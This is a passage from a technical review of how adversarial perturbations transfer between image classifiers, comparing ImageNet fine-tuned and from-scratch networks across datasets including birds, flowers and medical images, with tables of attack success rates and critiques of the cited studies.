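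The attack is weaker than it could be because it always pushes the same unit and gets one attempt per image. An attacker who could try several units and keep the most damaging result would do at least as well, but would need to query the private network.

A success rate of 3% doesn't mean that a from-scratch network is robust in general. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) makes this point about classifiers that try to recognise faked images. How well perturbations carried over depended heavily on which two networks were paired. A shared architecture mattered more with one attack, while shared pre-training and training data mattered more with another. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attacker computed the perturbation on a poorly matched network. The public ImageNet model is a poor match for a network trained from scratch on birds,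 but an attacker could use other models.

### How common attacks must be before the random start pays off

Training from scratch costs clean accuracy on every ordinary image and saves accuracy only on attacked ones. Which network is better depends on how many of the images are attacked. Call this share $p$. On the action photographs, the fine-tuned network has a clean accuracy of 77.19% and loses 73.75% of its correct answers when attacked, so its overall accuracy is

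$$77.19\,(1-0.7375\,p)$$

The from-scratch network has a clean accuracy of 51.90% and loses 5.82% of its correct answers:

$$51.90\,(1-0.0582\,p)$$

With no attacks, fine-tuning leads by 25 points. The two lines cross at $p\approx0.47$, so the random start gives more correct labels only if almost half of all images are attacked. The same sum for other datasets gives quite different answers:

| Dataset | Fine-tuned accuracy, all images attacked | From-scratch accuracy, all images attacked | Share of attacked images at which the two are equal |
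|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Dogs | 9% | about 67% | 0.16 |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | about 40% | about 66% | 0.23 |
| Stanford 40 Actions | 20% | 49% | 0.47 |
| Flowers-102 | 82% | about 85% | 0.77 |

Fine-tuning raises clean accuracy by about 8 points on both the birds and the flowers, but the attack through the public model fools the fine-tuned bird network far more often than the fine-tuned flower network. The flower network is so hard to attack this way that the network trained from a random start is more accurate only if more than three quarters of the images are attacked, and then only slightly.

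These shares are implausibly high for most uses. Hardly anyone perturbs photographs before giving them to an app that identifies birds. High shares are more plausible where people have a reason to cheat. If a platform uses a classifier to block forbidden pictures, the relevant share is the one among forbidden pictures, and most of those could come from people trying to get past the classifier.

The calculation also treats every mistake as equally bad. If a mistake on an attacked image is ten times as bad as one on an ordinary image, because someone is exploiting it, the two networks are equally good on the action photographs when about 8% of images are attacked, rather than 47%. A developer who can even roughly estimate how much worse one kind of error is than the other will learn more from this calculation than from the attack success rates alone.

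On the action photographs, the fine-tuned network is more accurate at every $p$, even when every image is attacked, unless the attack defeats it on more than about a third of the images it normally gets right. The attack's success rate is well above a third at a budget of 0.4, but it could easily be below that at the smaller budget of 8/255. If it is, a developer worried only about invisible perturbations from this attacker would have no reason to train from scratch. The thresholds are lower on the other datasets, at about 14% for the dogs, 10% for the birds and 9% for the flowers.

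### A larger study of shared backbones

Chin and colleagues tested one attack, which aims at a single unit. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested a more general attack on far more networks. They built 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones, which are pre-trained networks without their last layer, for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Flowers-102 and a set of pet photographs. They added one or three new layers to each backbone and trained either every weight or only the new layers. They then used perturbations made on one classifier to attack another, which gave about 20,000 comparisons.

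Most of the backbones were trained on ImageNet without its labels, using tasks such as predicting the colours of a black-and-white photograph or recognising two altered copies of the same picture. They therefore differ somewhat from the standard ImageNet classifiers that Chin and colleagues used.

The attack that uses only the backbone has no favourite unit. It tries to make the features of the altered image, $f(\tilde{x})$, point in a different direction from the features of the original, $f(x)$, by using PGD to increase

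$$1-\cos\big(f(x),f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of features point the same way and falls as they diverge. The attack needs no labels and begins with a small random change, because at the original image the cosine is at its maximum and the gradient is zero. A classifier built on these features then receives an inaccurate description of the image, whatever classes it predicts.

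This attack did better than Square Attack, which relies on the private network's outputs, and often came close to white-box PGD. On average, it also shifted the networks' class probabilities more than white-box attacks did. Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that publishing a backbone creates a serious risk for everyone who builds on it.

The comparison with white-box attacks supports that conclusion better than the comparison with Square Attack does. Square Attack had only 10 queries per image, a limit meant to be realistic, but attacks of this type usually need thousands, so the test was not demanding. The result shows that access to a public backbone helps an attacker more than 10 queries do.

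When the developer had frozen the backbone, perturbations computed on other classifiers built from the same backbone worked almost as well as white-box ones. They were much less effective when the developer had trained all the weights, which matches what Rezaei and Liu saw when they retrained more layers. The attack on the backbone alone still worked well against these networks, and it beat almost all the perturbations computed on other classifiers. This may be because those perturbations depend on class boundaries that the target may not share, while an attack that disrupts the features doesn't depend on any boundary.

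Arakelyan and colleagues also compared the backbone attack with an attack by someone who knows everything about the target except its final weights. They trained two sets of classifiers from the same backbone with the same datasets and methods, changing only the batch size, and used one set to attack the other. On average, attacks using only the backbone worked at least as well. Both attackers had the backbone, so the experiment shows that knowing the training data and method adds little once the attacker has the starting weights.

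Their averages for each backbone show how often networks misclassified images after a transferred attack. A selection:

| Backbone and how it learned | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers-102 | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SimCLR (matching altered copies) | 51.57% | 65.91% | 30.26% | 44.12% |
| ResNet-50, NPID (telling single images apart) | 58.37% | 80.39% | 49.77% | 48.42% |
| DeiT-Small, DINO (imitating its own outputs) | 63.37% | 85.08% | 26.56% | 47.26% |
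| ResNet-50, guessing colours | 89.86% | 98.07% | 24.91% | 50.12% |

These percentages count every misclassified image, including those that the network got wrong before the attack, so they are not attack success rates as defined earlier. An inaccurate network can therefore look vulnerable to the attack. For example, the networks that learned by guessing colours have error rates of about 90% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on CIFAR-100, close to what random guessing would produce with 10 and 100 classes. The attack may have reduced them to guessing, or they may never have done much better. On the flower dataset, three of the five colour-guessing backbones have exactly the same figure, 24.91%, although they differ in architecture or training data, so something other than the attack probably determines that number.

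With those caveats, the flowers dataset is the hardest to attack through the public model, as Chin and colleagues also found. The pets dataset is the next hardest for most backbones, and the two CIFAR datasets are the easiest.

The study has no from-scratch control because all 352 networks started from a public backbone, so the results don't show how much of the damage depends on shared weights and how much the same perturbations would do to any network. Chin and colleagues did include that control, and their gap between 89.36% on the dogs and at most 6.73% for any from-scratch network is too large to be noise. But they measured it with only one attack at one very large budget, and nobody has run the same comparison across the 21 backbones.

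## What fine-tuned networks inherit that makes them vulnerable

Fine-tuning leaves a network similar to the public ImageNet model it started from, so an attacker can use the public model to fool it. A close copy of a robust model would also be robust, but some of the patterns a network learns on ImageNet are *non-robust features*, which help predict the label and which a tiny perturbation can reverse. If fine-tuned networks inherit these features, they should also be vulnerable to white-box attacks, which don't rely on the public model.

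### How far fine-tuning moves a network

Chin and colleagues suspected that the transferred attack worked so well because the private networks resembled the public one, so they measured the resemblance in 25 ResNet-18 networks. There was one network for each combination of five datasets and five training methods: a linear classifier on frozen features, plain fine-tuning, L2-SP, DELTA and training from scratch. For each network they computed the distance between its weights and the public model's, $\lVert\theta-\theta^0\rVert_2$. They also computed how much the two models' activations differed on the training images, averaged over layers, which is the quantity DELTA penalises. The attack through the public model succeeded less often on networks that were further from it by either measure.

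Five of the 25 networks had started from random weights. These alone could produce much of this correlation, because they were far from the public model and hard to attack through it. The differences among the other 20 are more informative. DELTA keeps the activations near their old values, and its networks were easier to attack than plainly fine-tuned ones on all five datasets. On the flowers dataset, the attack success rate was 43.65% with DELTA and 14.07% with plain fine-tuning. L2-SP, which keeps the weights near their old values instead, raised the rate only to 16.75%. Similar activations therefore seem to matter more than similar weights, which makes sense because the attack works by pushing an activation.

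### Non-robust features

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) start from this point in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Take a task with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature $f(x)$ is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation within the budget:

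$$\text{useful: }\;\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big]>0\qquad\qquad \text{robust: }\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict an image's class, but small adversarial changes to the image can make it misleading. To show that such features are real patterns in the data, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a network classified it as a randomly chosen class, then relabeled the image as that class. Most of the new labels looked wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained only on these images classified ordinary test images far better than chance. Only the perturbations connected the images to their new labels, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the label in unaltered photographs.

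A toy model makes it clear how features this fragile can give high accuracy. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) use one in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, adapting it from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. Each image has $d$ weak features, and each feature equals $\eta y$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If $\eta$ is small, a single feature is barely better than a coin toss. But a classifier that averages all of them reduces the noise to $1/\sqrt d$, and it is right 99% of the time as long as

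$$\eta\ge\frac{2.33}{\sqrt d}$$

Averaging 10,000 weak features gives 99% accuracy when $\eta$ is only about 0.023. An attacker can cut that to 1% by shifting every feature by $2\eta$ against the label, which reverses the sign of the average's expected value. This shift is less than a twentieth of each feature's standard deviation.

### White-box attacks on seven datasets

In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang and colleagues compared ResNet-18 networks under a ten-step white-box PGD attack with a budget of 0.5, almost certainly on the 0–255 pixel scale. Six of their seven datasets, including NICO, contain photographs. They made the seventh, Alphabet, by shifting the 26 letters and adding noise, with 1,000 training images per letter. They trained each network from scratch, by fitting a linear classifier to frozen ImageNet features, or by full fine-tuning, and kept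 the learning rates that gave the best accuracy.

| Dataset | Scratch, clean | Scratch, attacked | Frozen features, clean | Frozen features, attacked | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.62% | 40.23% | 86.45% | 3.38% | 89.78% | 15.70% |
| NICO | 81.29% | 53.45% | 91.03% | 10.34% | 94.27% | 28.33% |
| Flowers | 61.29% | 55.96% | 87.98% | 8.23% | 91.98% | 27.86% |
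| Cars | 74.54% | 53.61% | 41.90% | 0.12% | 81.25% | 18.57% |
| Food | 74.52% | 28.24% | 58.59% | 0.74% | 78.93% | 22.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.44% | 57.33% | 78.48% | 0.00% | 95.54% | 1.34% |
| Alphabet | 100.00% | 99.92% | 59.60% | 0.00% | 99.94% | 2.90% |

On the pets, fine-tuning adds 29 points of clean accuracy but reduces robust accuracy by almost 25 points. The comparison is clearest on CIFAR-10 and the letters, where the two networks are equally accurate on unaltered images. Fine-tuning still lowers robust accuracy from 57.33% to 1.34% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.92% to 2.90% on the letters. Zhang and colleagues compare this to data poisoning, in which a model works normally on ordinary inputs but fails on particular ones.

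Networks with frozen features are the most fragile. Full fine-tuning gives higher clean accuracy and adversarial robustness on every dataset. A frozen network learns no new features from the target dataset, so the features that an attacker exploits must come from ImageNet. Fine-tuning all the weights replaces or weakens some of these features, but evidently leaves enough of them to keep the network vulnerable.

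Zhang and colleagues rank the networks by decline ratio, the share of clean accuracy that the attack removes. This could favour an inaccurate network, because one that recognises only 61% of the pets probably gets the easy pictures right, and those may be harder to attack. The ratio does make the effect look larger on the flowers, where it is eight times as high for the fine-tuned network (69.71% against 8.69%), while robust accuracy is only about half as high.

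The from-scratch network also has the higher robust accuracy on all seven datasets, so the metric isn't responsible for the ranking. Easy pictures can't explain the gap on the pets either. Even if every picture the fine-tuned network still got right under attack was one that the from-scratch network normally gets right, the fine-tuned network would have kept at most 26% of that easier group, compared with 66% for the from-scratch network.

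The from-scratch networks in this comparison are less accurate than they could be. Chin and colleagues reached 87.38% on the flowers dataset with the same architecture, compared with 61.29% here. The longer training that gives higher clean accuracy might also have made the networks more or less robust to attack.

### How much of the gap survives a stronger attack

Zhang and colleagues also ran FGSM and AutoAttack with the same budget of 0.5. Both attacks are white-box here, and the figures are robust accuracy:

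| Dataset | Scratch, FGSM | Scratch, PGD-10 | Scratch, AutoAttack | Fine-tuned, FGSM | Fine-tuned, PGD-10 | Fine-tuned, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 38.18% | 40.23% | 5.61% | 26.25% | 15.70% | 1.04% |
| NICO | 51.88% | 53.45% | 13.06% | 39.02% | 28.33% | 5.57% |
| Flowers | 55.20% | 55.96% | 3.48% | 39.00% | 27.86% | 11.35% |
| Cars | 52.20% | 53.61% | 3.46% | 25.06% | 18.57% | 2.46% |
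| Food | 28.86% | 28.24% | 2.45% | 12.19% | 22.30% | 0.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.10% | 57.33% | 18.61% | 24.52% | 1.34% | 0.41% |
| Alphabet | 99.87% | 99.92% | 99.69% | 75.83% | 2.90% | 0.00% |

AutoAttack removes most of the from-scratch networks' lead on the photographs. The gap shrinks from almost 25 points to under 5 on the pets, and from 35 points to 1 on the cars. On the flowers, the fine-tuned network correctly classifies more than three times as many images under attack as the from-scratch network. Zhang and colleagues' flower result contradicts their claim that the fine-tuned network has the lower accuracy under every attack they tried.

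The table also suggests that PGD-10 was too weak against the from-scratch networks. On five of the seven datasets, FGSM did slightly more damage to them than PGD, although FGSM takes one step and PGD takes ten. Against the fine-tuned networks, PGD was the stronger attack on every dataset but Food. One possible cause is the flat loss that Croce and Hein describe, since a network that has memorised a small training set can be extremely confident. The step size may have made this worse, because ten steps could move a pixel value by only 1.25 times the budget in total, which left little room to correct a wrong start.

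Still, these drops are very large. AutoAttack lowered the from-scratch flower network's accuracy to 3.48%, while PGD-10 with four times the budget left it at 39.31%. The two attacks may have applied the budget on different scales, since the paper doesn't specify the scale. If so, AutoAttack's low figures for the photographs partly reflect a larger perturbation. The comparison between the two kinds of network would still be fair, because both faced the same attack.

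In these measurements, training from scratch gives a large white-box advantage on tasks with plenty of training images, such as CIFAR-10 and the letters, but only a small one on the pets, cars and food under the more reliable attack. This matters for anyone with a small dataset, because the PGD figures alone make the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness look much better.

### Tracing the weakness back to ImageNet

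The white-box results show that fine-tuned networks are often less robust, but not why. Zhang and colleagues tested their explanation in five ways.

The first test compared the networks' activations using canonical correlation analysis. Given the activations of two networks on the same images, this method finds the weighted sum of units in one network that correlates best with a weighted sum of units in the other. It then repeats the search for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. On most datasets the fine-tuned network resembled the pre-trained network more than it resembled the network trained from scratch, even though the latter had learned the same task from the same images. This supports the idea that fine-tuning leaves most features in place, but it doesn't show that those features are fragile.

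A more direct test uses a *universal perturbation*, a single pattern that makes a network give one chosen label to almost any image it is added to. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network to produce such patterns for the letter classifiers. The pattern that made the fine-tuned network label images "A" looked like noise to a person, but the network classified the pattern alone as an A with 100% confidence. The corresponding pattern for the from-scratch network contained visible edges of the letter, so the attacker had to draw something like an A to fool that network.

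The researchers then tested the patterns that fooled the finished letter classifiers on the same networks at earlier points in training. The fine-tuned network was already highly vulnerable when it had trained on hardly any letters, so the weakness probably came from its ImageNet pretraining.

For the other datasets, they made universal perturbations on the pre-trained ImageNet model and used them against the networks trained on the target data. This is a transferred attack, like Chin and colleagues'. It clearly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but barely affected the from-scratch ones. Of all the tests, this is the strongest evidence that specific non-robust features survive fine-tuning, because the perturbations came entirely from the ImageNet model. It doesn't show how much of the white-box weakness these features cause, since a fine-tuned network could also learn other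 non-robust features from the new images.

The third test asks whether networks lose more robustness when the target images differ more from ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues passed both sets of images through the pre-trained network and compared the resulting features, $e_1$ for ImageNet and $e_2$ for the target dataset, by the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

$$\mathrm{MMD}=\sup_{J\in\mathcal{J}}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[J(e_1)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[J(e_2)\big]\Big)$$

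Here $J$ is any function from a chosen family $\mathcal{J}$, and the discrepancy is the largest difference between the two averages that any of these functions can produce. It is zero if the two sets of features have the same distribution. The fine-tuned networks' decline ratio tended to rise with this discrepancy. A plausible reason is that when the target images are unlike ImageNet's, few of the robust features, such as the shape of a wheel, apply to them, so the network has to rely on faint patterns that happen to separate the new classes.

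With only seven datasets, though, the correlation can't isolate the cause. The letters and CIFAR-10 have the highest decline ratios, at 97% and 99%. They are unlike ordinary photographs, but they also have small, simple images and many examples per class.

The last two tests varied the pre-training. Zhang and colleagues suppose that a network can use both robust and non-robust features, but relies more on the non-robust ones when it is too small for its task or the task is too hard. Their results mostly fit this idea, as smaller pre-trained networks and harder source tasks led to less robust fine-tuned networks. By this reasoning, ImageNet is a bad starting point for a small network, because telling its thousand classes apart requires every predictive pattern the network can find, including patterns an attacker can reverse.

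Model size doesn't have the same effect on every attack. Chin and colleagues fine-tuned the compact MobileNetV2 and the larger ResNet-18 with DELTA, then attacked each through its own public model. The average attack success rate was 50.75% for MobileNetV2 and 74.27% for ResNet-18. If limited capacity were the main influence on transferred attacks, the smaller network should have been more vulnerable. The two architectures differ in more than size, so this result doesn't refute the idea that limited capacity makes networks more vulnerable to white-box attacks, but it is evidence against choosing a bigger network as a defence.

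### Robustness rises and then falls during fine-tuning

Li and colleagues suggest instead that features learned in pre-training are relatively robust on the new task, and that a network picks up non-robust ones as it fits the target data. To test this, they measured robustness throughout ordinary fine-tuning, across 231 models. They used a vision transformer, an architecture that divides an image into patches and computes how they relate to each other. It was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with 14 million images and 21,843 classes. They attacked the models using white-box PGD with 15 steps and a budget of 1/255.

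On Caltech-256, a dataset of about 30,000 photographs in 256 classes, robust accuracy rose to about 25% after some 400 training steps, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within the first 1,000 steps.

The initial rise in robust accuracy is expected. The new last layer starts with random weights, so at first the network gets almost everything wrong, with or without an attack. Any training that makes it more accurate will also let it classify some attacked images correctly. The network then loses more than half of its robust accuracy while its clean accuracy stays high or improves. Li and colleagues attribute this fall to non-robust features in the target data, which give the network its last few points of accuracy.

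Robustness fell sharply on Caltech-256 and the bird and dog datasets as clean accuracy gained its final 10 points, but it stayed fairly steady on CIFAR-10 over the final 2 points. Li and colleagues think that fine distinctions, such as those between 200 species of bird, force the network to use more fragile details. A developer could stop training early, giving up some clean accuracy for more robustness, at least against small perturbations.

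Their explanation is incomplete, however. Even at its best, the Caltech-256 network classified only about a quarter of attacked images correctly, so it was far from robust before the decline began. Zhang and colleagues also found that a linear classifier on frozen features was the least robust kind of network. If the target data supplied most of the fragile features, it should have been the most robust, because its features never adapt to that data.

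The two accounts are compatible if a network inherits many non-robust features and then adds more. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which features come from which data. They also tested no networks trained from scratch, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning is better or worse than training from a random start.

Li and colleagues compared seven fine-tuning methods: full fine-tuning, a linear classifier, and five others that train at most about 4% as many weights as the network contains. Of these five, BitFit changes only the constants that each layer adds to its output, and Compacter inserts small trainable modules between the existing layers. For each method, they plotted the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy reached at any point in training and measured the area under the curve. BitFit did best on CIFAR-10, with an area of 0.21 against 0.11 for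 full fine-tuning, and Compacter did best on the birds, with 0.15 against 0.09. Training fewer weights can therefore give a better compromise between clean and robust accuracy, but the linear classifier, which freezes all the features, did worse than full fine-tuning, with 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.08 on the birds.

Only experiments support changing fewer weights, because Li and colleagues' mathematical argument that full fine-tuning should be worse doesn't hold. They extend the toy model so that fine-tuning adds $1/d$ to $k$ of the $d$ weights, and conclude that the network can reach 99% accuracy with even weaker features, of strength $2.33/\sqrt{k+d}$. They treat the updated weights as if they applied to $k$ additional, independent features, but these weights apply to the same features as before. If fine-tuning adds $1/d$ to every weight, it doubles them all and leaves every decision unchanged.

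### When fine-tuning improves white-box robustness

In contrast to the results on the seven datasets, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) found in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* that fine-tuned networks were more robust than from-scratch ones under white-box FGSM in all five of their comparisons. Four comparisons used pictures of digits. In one of these, a network trained on 600 handwritten digits from MNIST had a robust accuracy of 50.86% from scratch and 84.96% when it started from weights trained on SVHN, a collection of house numbers. The fifth comparison used small photographs, with 4,500 training images from STL-10 and starting weights trained on CIFAR-10.

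The measure of robustness doesn't explain the disagreement. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* attacks only the images that a network already classifies correctly. If its robust accuracy is a share of those images alone, the measure should favour the less accurate network, which was always the from-scratch one. If it is a share of all images, the fine-tuned networks' higher clean accuracy raises their robust accuracy, but not enough to account for the result. With 50 training digits, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by 5 points, from 91.59% to 96.58%, and robust accuracy by 14 points, from 71.45% to 85.49%.

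The weakness of FGSM explains at most part of the disagreement. The 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues also used FGSM, and its from-scratch networks did better on all seven datasets at a budget of 0.5 levels out of 255. But *Two Sides of the Same Coin* scales pixel values from -1 to 1, so its largest budget of 0.125 is about 16 levels, some 32 times as large. FGSM takes a single step, and a step of that size can easily overshoot.

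In at least one comparison, white-box FGSM clearly overstated the robustness of a network pretrained on MNIST and fine-tuned on USPS digits. Perturbations computed on the MNIST model reduced the network's accuracy to 17.53% at the largest budget, below its accuracy under white-box FGSM. Its true white-box robust accuracy at that budget was therefore at most 17.53%. The from-scratch network kept more than 80% accuracy against the transferred attack. Nobody has rerun these comparisons with a multi-step attack, which might change the white-box ranking.

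The most important difference is probably the source task. In all five comparisons, the network was pre-trained on the same classes it later had to recognise, either digits or nine kinds of animal and vehicle. Pre-training then works much like adding labelled examples of the target task. ImageNet pre-training, by contrast, covers a thousand classes, most of them unrelated to the target.

This reading also fits the link between robustness and distance from the source data. A closely related source dataset can make a fine-tuned network more robust to white-box attacks but easier to fool with perturbations computed on its public source model. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* found both effects in a network for MNIST digits that started from USPS, which also contains handwritten digits, compared with one that started from house numbers.

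*Two Sides of the Same Coin* suggests that fine-tuning also makes the loss smoother, because its fine-tuned networks had smaller gradients with respect to the pixels. This is weak evidence, since a network that is very confident in its correct answers has a small loss gradient even if a slightly larger perturbation would change the answer. The extra training data is a better-supported explanation, because adding examples to either the source or the target dataset made the digit networks more robust.

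## Where the resistance of from-scratch networks ends

When Chin and colleagues used the public ImageNet model to attack networks trained from scratch, at most 6.73% of the networks' correct answers became wrong. But that model had not been trained on the target network's task. An attacker with suitable images can train a surrogate on the same task, starting from random weights if the developer did.

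A short calculation shows why a closer match helps the attacker. Suppose the attacker changes an image by a small total distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss $L_F$ fastest. The target's loss $L_G$ on that image then changes by about

$$\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L_G\rVert_2\,\cos\big(\nabla_x L_F,\nabla_x L_G\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In a white-box attack the surrogate is the target, so the cosine is 1. If the surrogate's gradients are unrelated to the target's, the cosine is close to 0 and the perturbation affects the target little more than random noise would. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) call this cosine the gradient similarity in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* and treat it as one of two main influences on whether an attack transfers.

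Random initialization therefore protects a network only to the extent that it makes the network's gradients differ from the surrogate's. Two networks trained on the same images may have similar gradients even if their initial weights differ, especially if non-robust features are real patterns in the data, as Ilyas and colleagues argue.

### Surrogates trained for the same medical task

Bortsova and colleagues tested every combination of starting weights for the target and the surrogate. They used two architectures, Inception V3 and DenseNet-121, and three tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, 14 conditions in chest X-rays, and breast cancer that has spread to lymph node tissue. The attacker never had the target's weights and could not query it, but in the first experiment the attacker trained the surrogate on the same images the developer had used to train the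 target. These datasets were not small, with about 39,000 eye photographs, 44,000 X-rays and 147,000 tissue images.

The perturbation budget was 0.02 on a scale from -1 to 1, or about 2.6 levels out of 255. The results are AUCs averaged over FGSM and a 20-step PGD attack. An AUC of 1 means every diseased eye scores above every healthy one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. An attack can push the AUC below 0.5 by raising the scores of healthy eyes and lowering those of diseased ones.

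| Target's start | Surrogate's start | Architectures | Eyes | Chest X-rays | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | no attack | – | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random | no attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | same | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Random | Random | same | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random | ImageNet | same | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet | Random | same | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
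| ImageNet | ImageNet | different | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Random | Random | different | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random | ImageNet | different | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | Random | different | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

On the eye images, attacks transferred between two pre-trained networks of the same architecture lower the AUC from 0.94 to 0.00, a completely reversed ranking. Attacks between two from-scratch networks lower it much less, from 0.86 to 0.44, but a clinic could not use either kind of network under attack.

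A network trained from scratch on eye images has an AUC of 0.63 under attack when the surrogate started from ImageNet weights. The difference in initialization helps, but the network still loses most of its advantage over guessing. Random noise doesn't explain the loss, because from-scratch eye networks still had an AUC of 0.85 when Bortsova and colleagues shuffled the positions of the perturbation's pixel values.

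Chin and colleagues' from-scratch networks lost very little performance, even though the perturbation budget was about 40 times as large as in Bortsova and colleagues' study. The two studies differ in their tasks, dataset sizes and measures, but a likely reason for the contrast is that Bortsova and colleagues trained their surrogates on the same task as the target network.

The mismatch also protects fine-tuned networks. A fine-tuned eye network attacked from a from-scratch surrogate keeps an AUC of 0.80, more than a from-scratch network keeps against any surrogate in the table. A developer can't count on this protection, because an attacker would normally expect a medical classifier to start from ImageNet weights. The protection is also weaker for the X-rays, where a from-scratch surrogate lowers the fine-tuned network's AUC to 0.55.

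In the lymph node task, attacks between networks of the same architecture did more damage when both started from random weights (0.41) than when both started from ImageNet weights (0.61). Pre-training didn't improve clean AUC on this task, but improved it by 0.08 on the eye task and 0.03 on the X-ray task. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks that gain more accuracy from pre-training have kept more ImageNet features, and so have more in common with other pre-trained networks. Shared starting weights can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on the eye task also transferred better between Inception V3 and DenseNet-121 when both were pre-trained, even though their weights differ.

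This explanation is plausible, but it is based on three tasks. It also explains only why pre-training might not make attacks on the lymph node networks more transferable, not why it made those attacks less transferable.

### Targets with a few thousand training images

Attacks are also weaker when the attacker lacks the developer's training data. When the surrogate was a from-scratch eye network with the same architecture as the target but trained on a different set of 39,000 photographs, the from-scratch target's AUC fell to 0.56, compared with 0.44 when both networks were trained on the same data. With half as many photographs for the surrogate, the target's AUC fell only to 0.75. Keeping training images private can therefore protect a network about as much as using an unusual architecture.

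Bortsova and colleagues then trained targets on a tenth of the data (about 3,900 eye photographs, 4,000 X-rays and 14,900 tissue images). The surrogates started from the same kind of weights as the targets but learned from about ten times as many images, none of which the targets had used.

| Task | Target's start | No attack | Attacked, same architecture | Attacked, different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
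| Eyes | ImageNet | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Eyes | Random | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chest X-rays | ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Chest X-rays | Random | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Lymph nodes | ImageNet | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Lymph nodes | Random | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The from-scratch networks appear almost unaffected by attacks, but the eye network had an AUC of only 0.61 to begin with, so it had little performance to lose. The lymph node network is better evidence of resistance, since it was reasonably accurate and stayed so under attack, although the fine-tuned network also kept most of its AUC on that task.

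The results for the small lymph node targets are also evidence against the proposed link between accuracy and transferability. Pre-training slightly lowered the targets' clean AUC, but attacks between pre-trained networks did slightly more damage than attacks between networks trained from scratch.

These results apply better to a hospital with private images than to a developer who uses a public dataset, because an attacker can download the same bird or flower photographs as the developer. Bortsova and colleagues didn't test small targets against surrogates trained on the same images. They recommend random initialization only as an addition to explicit defences, and only if it doesn't reduce accuracy much. With 3,900 eye photographs, it reduces accuracy far too much to meet that condition.

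### When both networks learn from the same images

Attacks also transfer between from-scratch networks on CIFAR-10, where the attacker can train on the same public images. Mądry and colleagues had already studied transfer between networks that shared an architecture and a training method but had different random starting weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also changed the architecture, using a ResNet-18 as the surrogate and four other designs as targets, all trained from scratch. These are attack success rates for transferred PGD with a budget of 8/255:

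| How the surrogate was trained | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | Inception V3 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.9% | 71.4% | 80.1% | 93.0% |
| Heavy CutMix | 19.5% | 15.7% | 18.7% | 22.6% |
| Mild adversarial training | 87.8% | 82.7% | 84.7% | 92.2% |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 97.5% | 94.1% | 97.1% | 99.6% |

Training from scratch gives no general protection against transferred attacks. Adversarial images made with an ordinary surrogate fool the from-scratch targets at least 71% of the time. Even at a perturbation size of 4/255, the success rates range from 42% to 71%.

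The same targets would look quite robust in a test that used only the CutMix surrogate. CutMix pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels, which makes the surrogate's gradients less like the targets'. Sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights shift slightly, gives a much better surrogate.

These networks had 5,000 training images per class. Two networks that each memorise 20 photographs of every flower species may share fewer patterns. Bortsova and colleagues' results for targets trained on small datasets are consistent with this, but the surrogates were trained on different images from the targets, so dataset size may not explain those results.

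### Adversarially trained surrogates

Mild adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 surrogate more effective against three of the four targets. Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain this by a trade-off between gradient similarity and smoothness. A network is smooth if its gradient changes little when the image changes slightly. On a smooth surrogate, a direction that raises the loss at the original image usually keeps raising it farther from that image, which seems to help the perturbation work on other networks. Adversarial training with a small budget makes a network much smoother while lowering gradient similarity only a little. With a larger budget, smoothness improves little further, gradient similarity keeps falling, and attacks transfer less well.

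Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, report a similar benefit on ImageNet. They adversarially trained 36 architectures with a budget of 2/255, then computed transferred attacks with a much larger budget of 16/255. Their main comparison covers eight surrogates and 16 targets, and gives the targets' average accuracy on attacked images:

| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
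|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

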